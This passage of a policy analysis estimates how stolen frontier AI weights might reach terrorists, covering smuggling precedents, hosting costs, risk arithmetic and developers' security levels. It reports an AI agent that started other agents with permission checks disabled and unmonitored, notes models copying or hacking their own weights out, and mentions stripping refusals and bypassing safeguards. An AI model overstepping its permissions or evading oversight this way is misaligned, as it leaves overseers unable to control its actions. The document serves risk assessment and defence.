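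A small cult or a lone attacker has few of these features, so some of the people most likely to want a pandemic may be among the least likely to have criminal partners. An established group such as Hezbollah has such partners, but it also has followers, territory and a sponsor that it could lose.

Most known purchases are of ordinary goods and services. The Camorra, the Naples mafia, supplied the Basque group ETA with weapons and false documents. A Hezbollah faction apparently bought explosives from Syrian arms traffickers for its 1992 bombing of the Israeli embassy in Buenos Aires, which killed 29 people. Terrorists also pay criminals to launder money, and some send funds abroad through unlicensed money brokers.

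*Missing Connections* (Saiz and Reimer, 2023) surveyed the government units that track suspicious payments in 22 European countries. Fewer than 30 per cent expressed any confidence that criminals were helping to finance terrorism in their country. The survey may understate the problem, because France, Germany and Sweden, which had the most terrorist attacks in the EU in 2021, did not take part. But Europol, the EU's police agency, also finds little evidence of systematic cooperation between criminals and terrorists. Criminals have a reason to avoid terrorists, because a suspected connection brings in counterterrorism units, which have larger budgets and better surveillance.

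Some deals happen because the seller does not know who the customer is, or prefers not to know. A workshop in Brussels made hundreds of false identity documents, including some for the cell that attacked Paris in November 2015 and Brussels in March 2016. Guns, especially military ones, are harder to buy because sellers deal only with people they know.

According to PONARS Eurasia's *Beneath the Crime-Terror Nexus*, critics think researchers have vastly exaggerated the links between terrorists and criminals. Yet ICCT, a counterterrorism research centre in The Hague, cites a count of 47 jihadist attacks in the West between 2012 and mid-2016 in which half the attackers had a criminal past. Both can be true, because a former drug dealer may know where to buy a pistol even if no gang has decided to help terrorists. But such contacts are mostly local and are unlikely to include anyone with a frontier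 model.

### Hackers who help terrorists

The clearest case of a criminal hacker helping a terrorist group is that of Ardit Ferizi, a Kosovan who lived in Malaysia. On 13 June 2015 he broke into a server holding an American company's customer records, picked out about 1,300 US military or government employees, and gave their details to Junaid Hussain, an Islamic State recruiter. Hussain published them in August as a list of targets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *ISIL-Linked Kosovo Hacker Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, Ferizi admitted knowing that the group would use the data to "hit them hard". Lawfare reports that police in Kosovo had already arrested him several times for cybercrime.

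Ferizi seems to have acted out of sympathy rather than for money. A sympathiser like him is a more worrying source of a stolen model than a dealer, because the two sides don't have to agree on a price and the group has less reason to fear a trap. One sympathiser with access to a copy would be enough. But Ferizi took customer records from a company's web server, which is far easier than stealing a frontier model.

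Islamic State's own hackers were less capable than their publicity suggested. In January 2015 people calling themselves the CyberCaliphate took over the Twitter account of US Central Command, which embarrassed the military but gave them no access to its networks. The most damaging attack under the CyberCaliphate name took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air in April 2015, and investigators later traced it to Russian hackers. In 2016 the security company Flashpoint judged that Islamic State's supporters were still unsophisticated and poorly organised. Hezbollah seems to have better hackers. In January 2021 the Israeli company ClearSky linked it to a campaign that broke into about 250 servers, many of them at telecommunications companies.

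A group without hackers could try to hire some. In a study published in 2019, researchers from Google and the University of California, San Diego, posed as customers and asked 27 services to break into email accounts they controlled. Only five services made a real attempt, typically for $100 to $500. Larger firms take on bigger jobs. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, reported in 2020 that the Indian company BellTroX had targeted thousands of people, including journalists, campaigners and investors, for its clients. Private investigators often place the orders. One of them, Aviram Azari, earned more than $4.8 million over about five years by arranging such hacking, and an American court sentenced him to 80 months in prison in 2023. State contractors charge more. One such contractor, i-Soon, asked for up to $75,000 to break into a single inbox.

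No hack-for-hire firm is publicly known to have worked for a terrorist group. This is only modest evidence that none has, because a firm that takes orders through an investigator may not know who the real client is. The firms' limited skills are more reassuring. Most of them trick people into giving up passwords, which might let them read an engineer's email but would rarely be enough to take terabytes of weights from a frontier developer.

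### What happened when smugglers looked for terrorist buyers

Uranium smuggling is a useful test of whether people selling dangerous goods find customers who want to kill. In Georgia and Moldova, police and their informants repeatedly posed as the buyers:

| Sting | What the sellers offered | What police seized |
|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi, Georgia, February 2006 | 2 to 3 kg of enriched uranium | 79.5 g, enriched to 89 per cent |
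| Tbilisi, March 2010 | A sample, with more to follow | 18 g, enriched to 89 per cent |
| Chisinau, Moldova, August 2010 | Uranium | A piece of depleted uranium, which is hard to turn into a bomb |
| Chisinau, June 2011 | Bomb-grade uranium, at up to 1 kg a week | 4 g of highly enriched uranium |
| Chisinau, December 2014 | Uranium | 200 g, not enriched |
| Chisinau, February 2015 | Radioactive caesium for €2.5 million | A vial of a weaker form of caesium |

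Some of the sellers were keen to supply terrorists. *Isis nuclear smuggling gang* (Butler, Ghirda and Dearden, 2015) describes Teodor Chetrus, the middleman in the 2011 case, who hated the United States and wanted an Islamic buyer who would bomb Americans. In 2015 another middleman, Valentin Grossu, recommended his caesium as ideal for Islamic State. Criminals generally avoid terrorists, but the exceptions include people selling the most dangerous goods.

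But even a willing seller is hard to convince. Grossu took about 20 meetings to believe that the informant represented Islamic State. Chetrus's boss sold the uranium in instalments because he expected that any police posing as buyers would move in before he had handed over most of it. They did, and he escaped, as did the suspected supplier of the caesium. Chetrus served about three years in prison, and three people involved in the 2014 case had been in custody after earlier stings.

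The police were not always much more professional than the smugglers. Bronner recounts in *100 Grams (and Counting…)* that the Georgian investigators arrived for the final stage of the 2006 operation without cash and almost lost the seller. He had carried his uranium in plastic bags in his pocket and had already taken it past radiation detectors on the border.

In nuclear trafficking, real buyers were much scarcer than willing sellers. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler (2014), in *Nuclear Trafficking Issues in the Black Sea Region*, count 130 cases between 1991 and 2012 in which people tried to profit from radioactive material. Police and intelligence agencies intercepted 118 of them. Smugglers are usually caught while looking for a buyer. Zaitseva (2007), in *Organized Crime, Terrorism and Nuclear Trafficking*, examined 40 cases from 2001 to 2005 that seemed to involve organised crime and found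 no identified end-user.

The closest thing to a real buyer was a Sudanese doctor in the Chetrus case. Investigators found that Chetrus had also been dealing with the doctor, who wanted attack helicopters and armoured vehicles and seemed interested in uranium. A lawyer working with the smugglers had travelled to Sudan. The authorities never established whether the doctor represented a government or an armed group, or was acting alone.

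Some successful sales may have stayed secret, but the stings may also have made the trade look bigger than it was. A Georgian official said that smuggling through two breakaway regions began expanding when his side sent in buyers, according to the Arms Control Association's *HEU Smuggling Sting Raises Security Concerns* (2007). Zaitseva thinks German stings in the early 1990s prompted some of the smuggling they uncovered, and Germany banned such stings in 1996. Police who offered money for stolen weights might tempt someone to steal them.

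Someone selling a stolen model could let a distant customer try it online, without carrying a sample across a border, but the customer could still be cheated. Smugglers have passed off smoke detector parts as weapons-grade plutonium, and a swindler could similarly pass off a free open-weight model as a stolen frontier model. A group without a biologist might not notice the difference until its project failed.

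### What it takes to run a copy

Suppose that the stolen model has 2 trillion parameters and that someone has compressed it to 4 bits for each. Eight bits make a byte, so the files take up:

2 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1 trillion bytes, or about 1 terabyte

To run quickly, the whole model has to fit in the memory of AI processors. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them have 1,128 gigabytes. The model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, leaving 128 for working memory, which stores the conversation so far. That is probably enough for one user. A model twice as large would need about twice as many processors.

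In 2025 specialist cloud companies rented out H200s for roughly $2 to $4 an hour each, and a server with eight of them cost around $300,000 to $400,000 to buy. Prices have probably changed since then, but they give a fair idea of the scale:

| Way of running the model | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Renting eight H200s for 100 hours, at $4 each per hour | $3,200 |
| Renting them continuously for a month | $23,000 |
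| Buying a server with eight H200s | $300,000 to $400,000, plus electricity |

The dozens of queries that Anthropic expects a non-expert to need might well fit into 100 hours. Renting the hardware for that long would cost about $6,400, even if prices had doubled since 2025. Many individuals could afford that, and Aum Shinrikyo could have bought dozens of servers.

A patient user could manage with cheaper equipment. In January 2025 an engineer published a design for a $6,000 computer that could run DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter R1 without AI processors. The computer produced six to eight word fragments a second, so a 1,000-word answer would take about three minutes. A 2-trillion-parameter model would need more memory, which has become more expensive, and would probably run more slowly. Such speeds would be too slow for a commercial service, but they might be enough for one person with a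 few questions a day.

Hardware therefore rules out fewer people than the size of the files suggests. Software could be a bigger problem. An open-weight model normally comes with what people need to run it, but a thief might take the weights without the developer's program for running them. The recipient would then have to work out how the parts of the model fit together, which takes rare skill. A seller who had already run the model could include the solution.

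Someone would also have to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Researchers have done this with Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, although the process can make a model less capable.

### A private copy or an account with a criminal

A terrorist might prefer to pay a criminal who already had the model running. The customer would need only a laptop and a way to pay, while the host would provide the computers and software and stop the model from refusing requests. The host would have less reason to ask questions than someone selling a copy and, like the forgers in Brussels, might never learn that one of the customers was a terrorist.

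Criminals already sell access to AI models. In 2023 one advertised WormGPT, a chatbot without safeguards, for about €60 to €100 a month. Its creator closed it that August after it attracted publicity. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found that two later products with the same name ran on well-known commercial and open-weight models. A stolen frontier model would presumably cost much more, but a host could spread the cost over many customers.

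Some hosts might block questions about biological weapons to protect themselves. In May 2021, after a ransomware attack shut down a major American fuel pipeline, several criminal forums banned advertisements for ransomware because it was attracting too much attention. A host who learned a customer was planning a pandemic would have far more to fear, and might report the customer.

The customer would also be trusting the host with a record of the plot. In 2020 French and Dutch police secretly read millions of messages on EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals. The FBI secretly ran a similar network, ANOM, which led to more than 800 arrests by June 2021. Police could also take over a criminal AI service or set one up themselves.

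The three ways of using a stolen model expose a terrorist to different people:

| | Account with a criminal host | Copy on rented computers | Copy on the group's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might notice the user? | The host, or police who control the service | The seller of the copy and the rental company | The seller of the copy and the hardware supplier |
| What might they see? | Every question and answer | The sale, the payments and the computing power used | The purchases, but not the questions |
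| Who can stop the use? | The host or the police, at once | The rental company, though the user keeps the files | Only someone who finds the computers |

Someone using an account risks exposure with every question, while someone buying a copy faces most of the danger during the purchase. A lone attacker would probably choose an account because it requires less money, skill and trust. A disciplined group with its own engineers has more reason to want a copy, but it would first have to deal with a seller who might be a swindler or an undercover police officer.

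If someone published the weights, a terrorist group or a lone attacker could download them without meeting a seller. The lone attacker could run them on rented computers for a few thousand dollars.

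## Combining the routes into an estimate

The chance that a stolen model reaches a mass-casualty misuser by any one route is the product of three numbers:

Yearly chance = T × L × A

- **T** is the chance that a given thief takes the weights in a year.
- **L** is the chance that a copy leaves the thief by a given route within its useful life.
- **A** is the chance that a mass-casualty misuser then obtains the copy and gets it running.

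An assessor multiplies the three factors for each combination of thief and route, then adds the results. A state that uses the model in its own weapons programme doesn't need it to leak, so that danger belongs in a separate estimate, such as Anthropic's for novel weapons.

The total is the chance that a misuser gets the model. The added risk of an attack also depends on uplift. Uplift is best treated as a separate factor because it depends on biology and laboratory skill, and because the evidence for it comes from trials rather than from the history of spies and smugglers.

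L depends on how often the thief loses copies and on how long a lost copy still matters. If copies leak at a constant rate of h a year and the useful life is w years, the chance that nothing leaks in that time is exp(−hw), so:

L = 1 − exp(−hw)

With a leak rate of 10 per cent a year and a useful life of half a year, hw is 0.05 and L is 4.9 per cent. For numbers this small, L is almost equal to hw, so doubling either the leak rate or the useful life nearly doubles the risk.

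The constant rate is a simplification. A contractor who secretly keeps a copy does so on the day of delivery, while A.Q. Khan made his first known sale about 12 years after he stole the centrifuge designs.

### A worked example

The inputs below are illustrative round numbers, not measurements. A stolen copy is useful for six months, and a state has a 10 per cent chance of stealing one in any year.

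| Route | T | Leak rate (h) | L | A | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state steals the weights and someone sells a copy privately | 10% | 10% | 4.9% | 2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| A state steals the weights and someone publishes them | 10% | 4% | 2.0% | Near 1 | 1 in 500 |
| An insider at the developer publishes the weights | 0.5% | None | 1 | Near 1 | 1 in 200 |

The last route has no leak rate because the insider steals and publishes the model in one act. Together the three routes give a chance of about 0.7 per cent a year, or 1 in 140.

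If the weights are published, "near 1" is slightly too high, because anyone can download the files but somebody still has to want them before open-weight models catch up. Righetti's assumptions imply about five attempts a year once a sufficiently capable AI exists. If a published copy stayed useful for three months, the chance of at least one attempt in that time would be about 70 per cent.

In this example, sales happen two and a half times as often as publication but account for a twentieth as much risk, because a published copy is 50 times as likely to reach a misuser. Even if someone sold every copy that a state stole, the yearly chance from sales would be 10 per cent × 2 per cent, or 1 in 500, which is no more than the chance from publication.

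### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

A model stolen on the day of its release stays useful for about as long as open-weight models take to match it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

Those figures grow by a day every day until someone publishes a better model. The Kimi weights that Moonshot published on 4 November matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. A thief who took Fable 5.1 on its release day would therefore have had about two months before anyone could download an equally good model.

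That lag was unusually short. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months from January to late May 2026. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up once the older closed model was no longer significantly better. When it required the open-weight model to score higher, the average rose to six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

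These figures may all be too low for a weapon-maker. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Someone working on a virus needs help with problems that appear on no public test, so the longer lag may be more relevant.

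The lag also varies by skill. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar in overall ability to an American model from December 2025, but similar in hacking ability to one from February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the same model four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025.

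Claude Mythos Preview is the best real example for estimating how long stolen weights would stay useful. Anthropic restricted it in April 2026 because it could build complete hacking tools without human help. By September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which has strong abilities of the same kind, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of that paper's simulated tests. A copy of Mythos Preview stolen in April would therefore have given hackers a lead of roughly five months, or perhaps slightly longer, since *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

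None of these measurements isolates biology, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities. The lag in biology could be longer because Anthropic's classifiers make it harder for other companies to distil that skill. For a released model, six months is a reasonable working estimate of the lag, with a plausible range of two to ten months.

### The extra lead of an unreleased model

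A thief could also take an unreleased model. Its useful life is the usual lag plus the developer's internal lead, which is the time by which it is ahead of public models.

Evidence about internal leads is thin. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Model 2 was only about a month of normal progress ahead on the company's overall capability index in August. He suspects this understates the lead, because Model 2 improved much more at diagnosing research problems. Older leads were longer. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept its o1 model secret for ten months, but companies later began to release models soon after training them.

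That habit may be ending. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies now have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at both are debating whether to keep future models internal. Her sources did not say how many months ahead the unreleased models are.

Adding an internal lead of one to ten months to a typical lag of four to seven gives a useful life of five to 17 months. None of this evidence supports a useful life as long as two years, but that could happen if the leading companies stopped releasing their best models, because competitors need to query a model to distil it.

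### When the useful life is two years

| Route | Useful life of six months | Useful life of two years |
|---|---|---|
| Private sale after a state theft | L = 4.9%, 1 in 10,000 | L = 18%, 1 in 2,800 |
| Publication after a state theft | L = 2.0%, 1 in 500 | L = 7.7%, 1 in 130 |
| Publication by an insider | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

A longer useful life gives a state that stole the weights more time to lose its copy. When the useful life exceeds about 15 months, publication after a state theft overtakes publication by an insider as the most likely route. Few released models would stay ahead for that long, but an unreleased one might.

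A leak on the last useful day counts the same in these chances as a leak on the first, although it adds almost no expected deaths. Including uplift corrects for this. Righetti's figures imply about 12,000 extra expected deaths for each year in which a sufficiently capable AI is freely available. If a model's useful life is six months, an insider who publishes it at once gives misusers the full six months, while a state's copy leaks halfway through on average. The insider route then adds about 30 expected deaths a year and the state route about 6. If the useful life is two years, the insider route is only slightly more dangerous, adding about 120 expected deaths a year against 93 for the state route.

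The death figures are probably too high for current models. They assume a model that can pass both of Righetti's tests, and they don't account for the help attackers could already get from open-weight models. Hong and colleagues measured uplift by comparison with people using only the internet. A better measure would compare people using the stolen model with people using the best free one.

### How the sum can mislead

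Multiplying averages gives the wrong answer when the same cause affects several inputs. Suppose that a careful intelligence service has a 3 per cent chance of stealing the weights and a publication rate of 1 per cent a year, while a careless one has a 17 per cent chance and a rate of 7 per cent. The averages are 10 and 4 per cent, as in the example. But calculating the risk for each service separately and then averaging gives about 1 in 330, not 1 in 500, because the service more likely to steal the weights also has the higher publication rate. Using many contractors could produce this pattern, since it lets a state attempt more thefts but gives it less control over the results.

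Double counting is just as easy. If a contractor sells a copy to a criminal who publishes it, the case could appear under both sale and publication. The simplest rule is to count it once, under the event that finally gives misusers access.

The example contains a less obvious double count. Its 10 per cent rate for private sales matches the rough loss rate for the NSA, the CIA and the exploit company Trenchant, but only Trenchant's loss was a sale, while the other two ended in publication. Splitting the three losses by type gives about 3 per cent a year for sales and 7 per cent for publication. At those rates, the risk from sales falls to about 1 in 30,000 and the risk from publication after a state theft rises to about 1 in 300.

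Even these corrected rates come from American organisations that lost their own tools. A Chinese contractor that already sells surplus data might sell copies far more often, while a service that keeps its copy in one guarded building might almost never lose it.

The 0.5 per cent estimate for insiders rests on an assumption that 50 people could leak the weights and a guess at how likely each is to do so. The leading developers have gone 12 company-years without a known public leak, but that is only weak evidence that the rate is 0.5 per cent rather than 5 per cent, which would make the risk from this route 1 in 20.

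When an input is this uncertain, using a middle value can miss most of the risk. Suppose the publication rate after a state theft is equally likely to be 0.4 or 40 per cent. Using the geometric mean of the two rates, 4 per cent, gives a risk of 1 in 500. Calculating the risk at each rate and then averaging gives about 1 in 110. An assessor should therefore calculate the risk across the whole range of plausible inputs, then average the results.

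Comparisons between routes also have to cover the same attackers. Suppose a private buyer resembled Aum Shinrikyo and the model raised its chance of starting an epidemic by ten percentage points. At 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, the average Righetti's figures imply, private sales would add about 14 expected deaths a year, more than the 6 from publication after a state theft. But Righetti's figures cover only lone attackers and very small groups. A group like Aum could download a published model too, so it has to appear in both totals or in neither.

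Adding up the risks from several developers creates a similar problem. Anthropic distinguishes the "marginal" risk its systems add to the risk from other developers from the "absolute" risk if every developer had similar models and practices. If two equally capable models leak in the same month, the second adds little, so a simple sum is slightly too high. But if each developer reported only its marginal risk, each could call its own contribution small because of the others' models, even when the total was large.

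Finally, the sum leaves out any route that nobody has thought of. The example omits a criminal host who sells accounts on a stolen model, and a domestic AI company that trains a model on the stolen one and publishes the result. If a state had a 30 per cent chance of sharing the weights with such a company, and the company had a 10 per cent chance of publishing a model with most of the same abilities in time, the yearly chance would be 10 per cent × 30 per cent × 10 per cent, or about 1 in 330. That is higher than the risk from publication of the stolen files themselves. An assessor could add a line for unknown routes and set it at, say, a quarter of the total. Any such figure is arbitrary, but so is the zero implied by leaving the line out.

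### Which inputs could change the ranking

Each threshold below assumes that the other inputs stay as they are in the six-month example.

| Input | Value in the example | Value that changes the order | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful life | 6 months | Above 15 months | Publication after a state theft overtakes publication by an insider |
| Yearly chance of a state theft | 10% | Above 25% | The same |
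| Publication rate after a state theft | 4% | Above 10% | The same |
| Yearly chance that an insider publishes | 0.5% | Below 0.2% | The same |
| Chance that a private sale reaches a misuser | 2% | Above 40% | Private sale overtakes publication after a state theft |

Useful life is the easiest of these to measure. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, publishes scores for models from nine companies on more than a dozen measures, including a test of practical virology knowledge. For each new open-weight model, an assessor could find the first closed model with the same score and count the months between them. Leading models already beat human experts, so the harder tests will be more informative. The internal lead is harder to measure, but a developer could tell a government when its unreleased models first reached each score.

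Testers with real access to a developer's systems would provide better evidence about state theft. The assessors behind the December security ratings reportedly lacked that access. Former intelligence officers and defectors might also help. To estimate the publication rate, a researcher could list agencies and contractors that hold secret hacking tools, then look for losses at every one. This would avoid the bias of studying only organisations already known to have lost something.

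A developer can investigate its own insider risk more directly, for example by checking its records for attempts to get around the controls on the weights. This is worth doing early because insiders are the largest source of risk in the example, and the rate used for them is little more than a guess.

Refining the estimated chance that a private sale reaches a misuser is less worthwhile, because the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 20 to change the ranking. Court records and seized messages could show who buys from exploit brokers and whether those buyers resell.

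## Choosing security measures in light of the estimate

AI developers usually decide how well to protect a model's weights based on what the model could help someone do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that protecting weights is a common element. But the companies don't all aim to stop the same thieves.

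### How developers match protection to threat

Anthropic recommends that the whole industry take precautions against "opportunistic theft" when a model could help novices make known weapons, and adopt roughly SL4 security when a model could help expert teams make novel ones. Both levels depend on how well the likely misuser could steal the weights.

Anthropic promises less for its own models. In May 2025 it removed all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working for a state, from the list of thieves its current standard has to stop. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change matters because publication by an insider is the largest risk in the worked example.

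Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated in April 2026, recommends "Security Level 2+" for a model that could help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This level is RAND's SL2 plus measures, such as background checks and simulated attacks by skilled hackers, against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Earlier versions recommended only SL2, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff.

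Google accepts that a leak of such a model could be highly damaging, because some of these weapons are hard to defend against. But it thinks the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be as good at stealing as an OC3 group. Like Anthropic's recommendation, this reasoning doesn't cover a more skilled thief who later loses a copy. Google does consider theft by states when it discusses hacking, but argues that defenders could adapt after a theft, so the benefit of higher security would not justify the harm to innovation. That argument doesn't work for biology, where Google itself says defence is harder.

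Google reserves its highest security levels for models that speed up AI research. It recommends SL3 once a model has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 once a model could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. Since all of a model's skills are in the same files, applying SL4 because of its research ability also protects its biology skills at that level.

Google DeepMind also may accept weaker security if other companies protect similar models no better, and it says its recommendations will be of limited use unless the whole field adopts them. Accepting weaker security because others do is reasonable when several companies have equally good models, since a thief can choose the worst-defended one. But it is a poor reason for a company whose model is well ahead, since a thief can't get one as good anywhere else.

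OpenAI is the hardest company to compare. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, distinguishes a model that helps novices make known biological or chemical threats from one that helps experts develop a highly dangerous new one. Its security measures include encryption, approval by several people, detailed logs and restricted outgoing traffic. But the framework does not link these measures to either kind of model, or name a RAND level they should meet or a class of attacker they should stop, so outsiders can't tell from it whether OpenAI is preparing for a gang or an intelligence service.

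OpenAI also has an older, separate policy, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under that policy, a "High" level of biological ability triggers security controls, but the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to the more dangerous "Critical" level. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the policy because its Astra model was close to the Critical level for hacking, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level.

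### Is SL3 enough against terrorism?

One view is that defending against states adds little protection from terrorists. A state has strong reasons to keep a stolen model to itself, and terrorists who can't steal the weights have to use the developer's products or an open-weight model. On this view, a developer with SL3 security and strong product safeguards has done enough to guard against terrorism. This assumes that no one else gets the state's copy until openly available models catch up.

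The opposing view is that theft by a state is a step towards publication. SL3 might stop gangs and most employees, but a state could still take the weights and then lose them through a contractor, an official or a domestic AI company. This view assumes that such losses are reasonably likely while the model is still useful.

The worked example gives a rough way to compare the two. Suppose that reaching SL3 cuts the chance of publication by an insider by four-fifths, and that going on to SL4 cuts the chance of a state theft by four-fifths. The expected deaths avoided each year would be:

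| Step | Useful life of six months | Useful life of two years |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching SL3 | 24 | 96 |
| Going on from SL3 to SL4 | 5 | 74 |

The cuts of four-fifths are assumptions, and the death figures behind them are probably too high for current models, so the comparison between the rows is more useful than the numbers themselves. The further step from SL3 to SL4 does about a fifth as much good as SL3 if the useful life is six months, and about three-quarters as much if it is two years.

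The table uses a publication rate of 4 per cent a year after a state theft. If the rate were 40 per cent, publication after a state theft would be more than three times as likely as publication by an insider, even with a useful life of six months. The table also leaves out domestic AI companies. If they publish models based on stolen ones as often as the earlier example assumed, state theft leads to publication about as often as insider theft does. The harm would probably be smaller, because a company needs time to train its own model and openly available models would be catching up during that time.

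SL3 is therefore the right first target on either view. Security reviewers reportedly place both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below it. If open-weight models will match a released model within months, SL3 and good product safeguards probably achieve most of what weight security can do against terrorism. SL4 becomes worthwhile for that purpose alone when a model is far ahead of open-weight models, or when the likely thief relies on many contractors or might share the model with companies that publish their weights.

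### Other reasons to stop states

A developer that considers SL3 sufficient against terrorists may still need SL4. A state could steal the model for its own weapons programme, or for hacking and surveillance. If the model can automate AI research, a thief with enough computers could also use it to quickly build much more powerful models, which Google DeepMind thinks could be catastrophic.

Better security also protects against the models themselves. Google notes that the same measures make it harder for a model to copy its own weights out of the company. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it now has to guard against its own models hacking their way out of its systems, as well as against thieves.

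These reasons are strong enough that a developer with a frontier model should probably aim for SL4 whatever it thinks about the risk of terrorism. The estimate is more useful for deciding which measures to adopt first.

### Measures against insiders

Anthropic's 2024 plans included a strict version of two-person approval, with temporary access, the fewest permissions needed for the job, a written justification and a physical security key. This safeguard still depends on the second person's willingness to refuse, which is hardest when senior staff make the request. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

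Software can also act as an insider. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an AI agent at the company that started other agents with their permission checks switched off, on computers with very sensitive resources. Nobody was monitoring them, and staff found out only because one agent deleted a large number of jobs. If it had copied a file, there would have been no missing data to alert them. Approval rules therefore have to cover automated accounts as well as employees.

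Limits on outgoing data give a developer time to notice a theft. In a security effort that began in April 2026, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights. Some traffic still has to leave so that customers can receive responses, and a patient thief could hide stolen data in it. Limits on outgoing data also don't stop someone from carrying a drive out of a data centre.

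For the drive, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training and paused most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. If the engineers spent three months on it, their time alone came to nearly 40 years of work. The work also protected customer data and made Anthropic's systems more reliable, so only part of the effort counts toward weight security.

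A cheaper measure from the 2024 plans is to leave files of fake weights where a thief would look. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open them, so any attempt is a good warning. The fake files work best against outsiders, because an employee may know which files are real.

### Fewer copies, with a mark in each

To avoid leaks like those of LLaMA and Mistral, a developer can let most partners send requests to the model without giving them the weights, and can run it in fewer data centres. If each site had a 1 per cent chance of losing a copy in a year, the chance of losing at least one copy would be nearly 10 per cent with ten sites and about 3 per cent with three.

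Using fewer sites leaves developers with less computing capacity, which they badly need, and some customers may want the model on machines they control. The remaining sites also have to be secure, since three careless hosts could be worse than ten careful ones. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require companies that host models to secure their systems. That would help with partners a developer can't avoid, although a legal minimum may fall well short of SL4.

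A developer can also put a different hidden mark in each copy by changing a few weights so slightly that the model behaves the same. If the files leak, the mark shows whose copy they came from. This is cheap, though the developer has to keep track of the versions and check that each one works. Marking would probably deter a partner's employee who expects to remain anonymous, but would do little to deter a state.

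Further training or compression may damage a mark, and someone with two copies can compare them to find the differences. A new model trained on the stolen model's answers would not contain the mark. Even an intact mark identifies the copy, not the person who took it.

### What governments can add

Intelligence agencies may learn that a foreign service is targeting a developer before the developer notices. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) suggest that the US government share such information with developers, help vet their staff and test their defences with simulated attacks. They expect this cooperation to improve security only in some areas and at some companies, because each company could choose whether to take part.

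Mitch and colleagues also studied seven existing security regimes, including those for nuclear and chemical sites, and concluded that binding government standards would do the most to protect weights from states. Such standards would also impose the highest costs on the industry. An intelligence agency that shares a warning could lose its source if the warning reveals how the agency learned of the threat, so agencies may share too little or wait too long.

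A government can also try to reduce leakage after a theft by warning the thief that a leaked copy could help terrorists attack the thief's own population, and that a contractor or domestic company might leak the model without permission. The government could recommend keeping the model in one guarded data centre and away from companies that publish weights.

In a partial precedent, the United States secretly spent almost $100 million after September 2001 helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons, although it had long opposed the programme. Pakistan accepted the help but limited what the Americans could see, because it feared they wanted to find and disable the weapons. A state that had stolen a model might similarly suspect that advice about storing it was an attempt to locate it.

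Issuing the warning takes almost no resources. But a warning issued after a particular theft would reveal that the victim knew about it, and the thief might move the model or look for the victim's source. It could also sound like acceptance of the theft. A general warning to all capable states, before any theft, would avoid both problems. Neither kind of warning would stop an official who was willing to betray the state for money.

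### Checking DNA orders

Many companies that make DNA to order compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This can stop someone from making a virus whether they used a stolen model, an open-weight model, a jailbreak or no AI at all.

By the estimate's figures, better screening would be very worthwhile. Righetti expects about 2,000 deaths a year from epidemics caused by lone attackers, even without a more capable AI. Preventing 5 per cent of them would save about 100 lives a year. In the six-month example, publication by insiders and publication after state theft together add only about 36 deaths a year. All these numbers are uncertain, but screening reduces a danger that exists whether or not anyone steals a model.

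Screening DNA orders takes staff time, raises false alarms and delays legitimate researchers. Its gaps are more serious. Some companies do not screen, and some laboratories can make DNA on their own machines. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. An update caught most of them, but not all. Screening also does nothing to stop someone from making nerve agents or growing bacteria from a natural sample. It therefore needs regular software updates and rules that cover every supplier, and it can't replace weight security.

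### The first weeks after a suspected theft

A developer will probably have to act before it knows whether the thief has a complete copy. The order matters:

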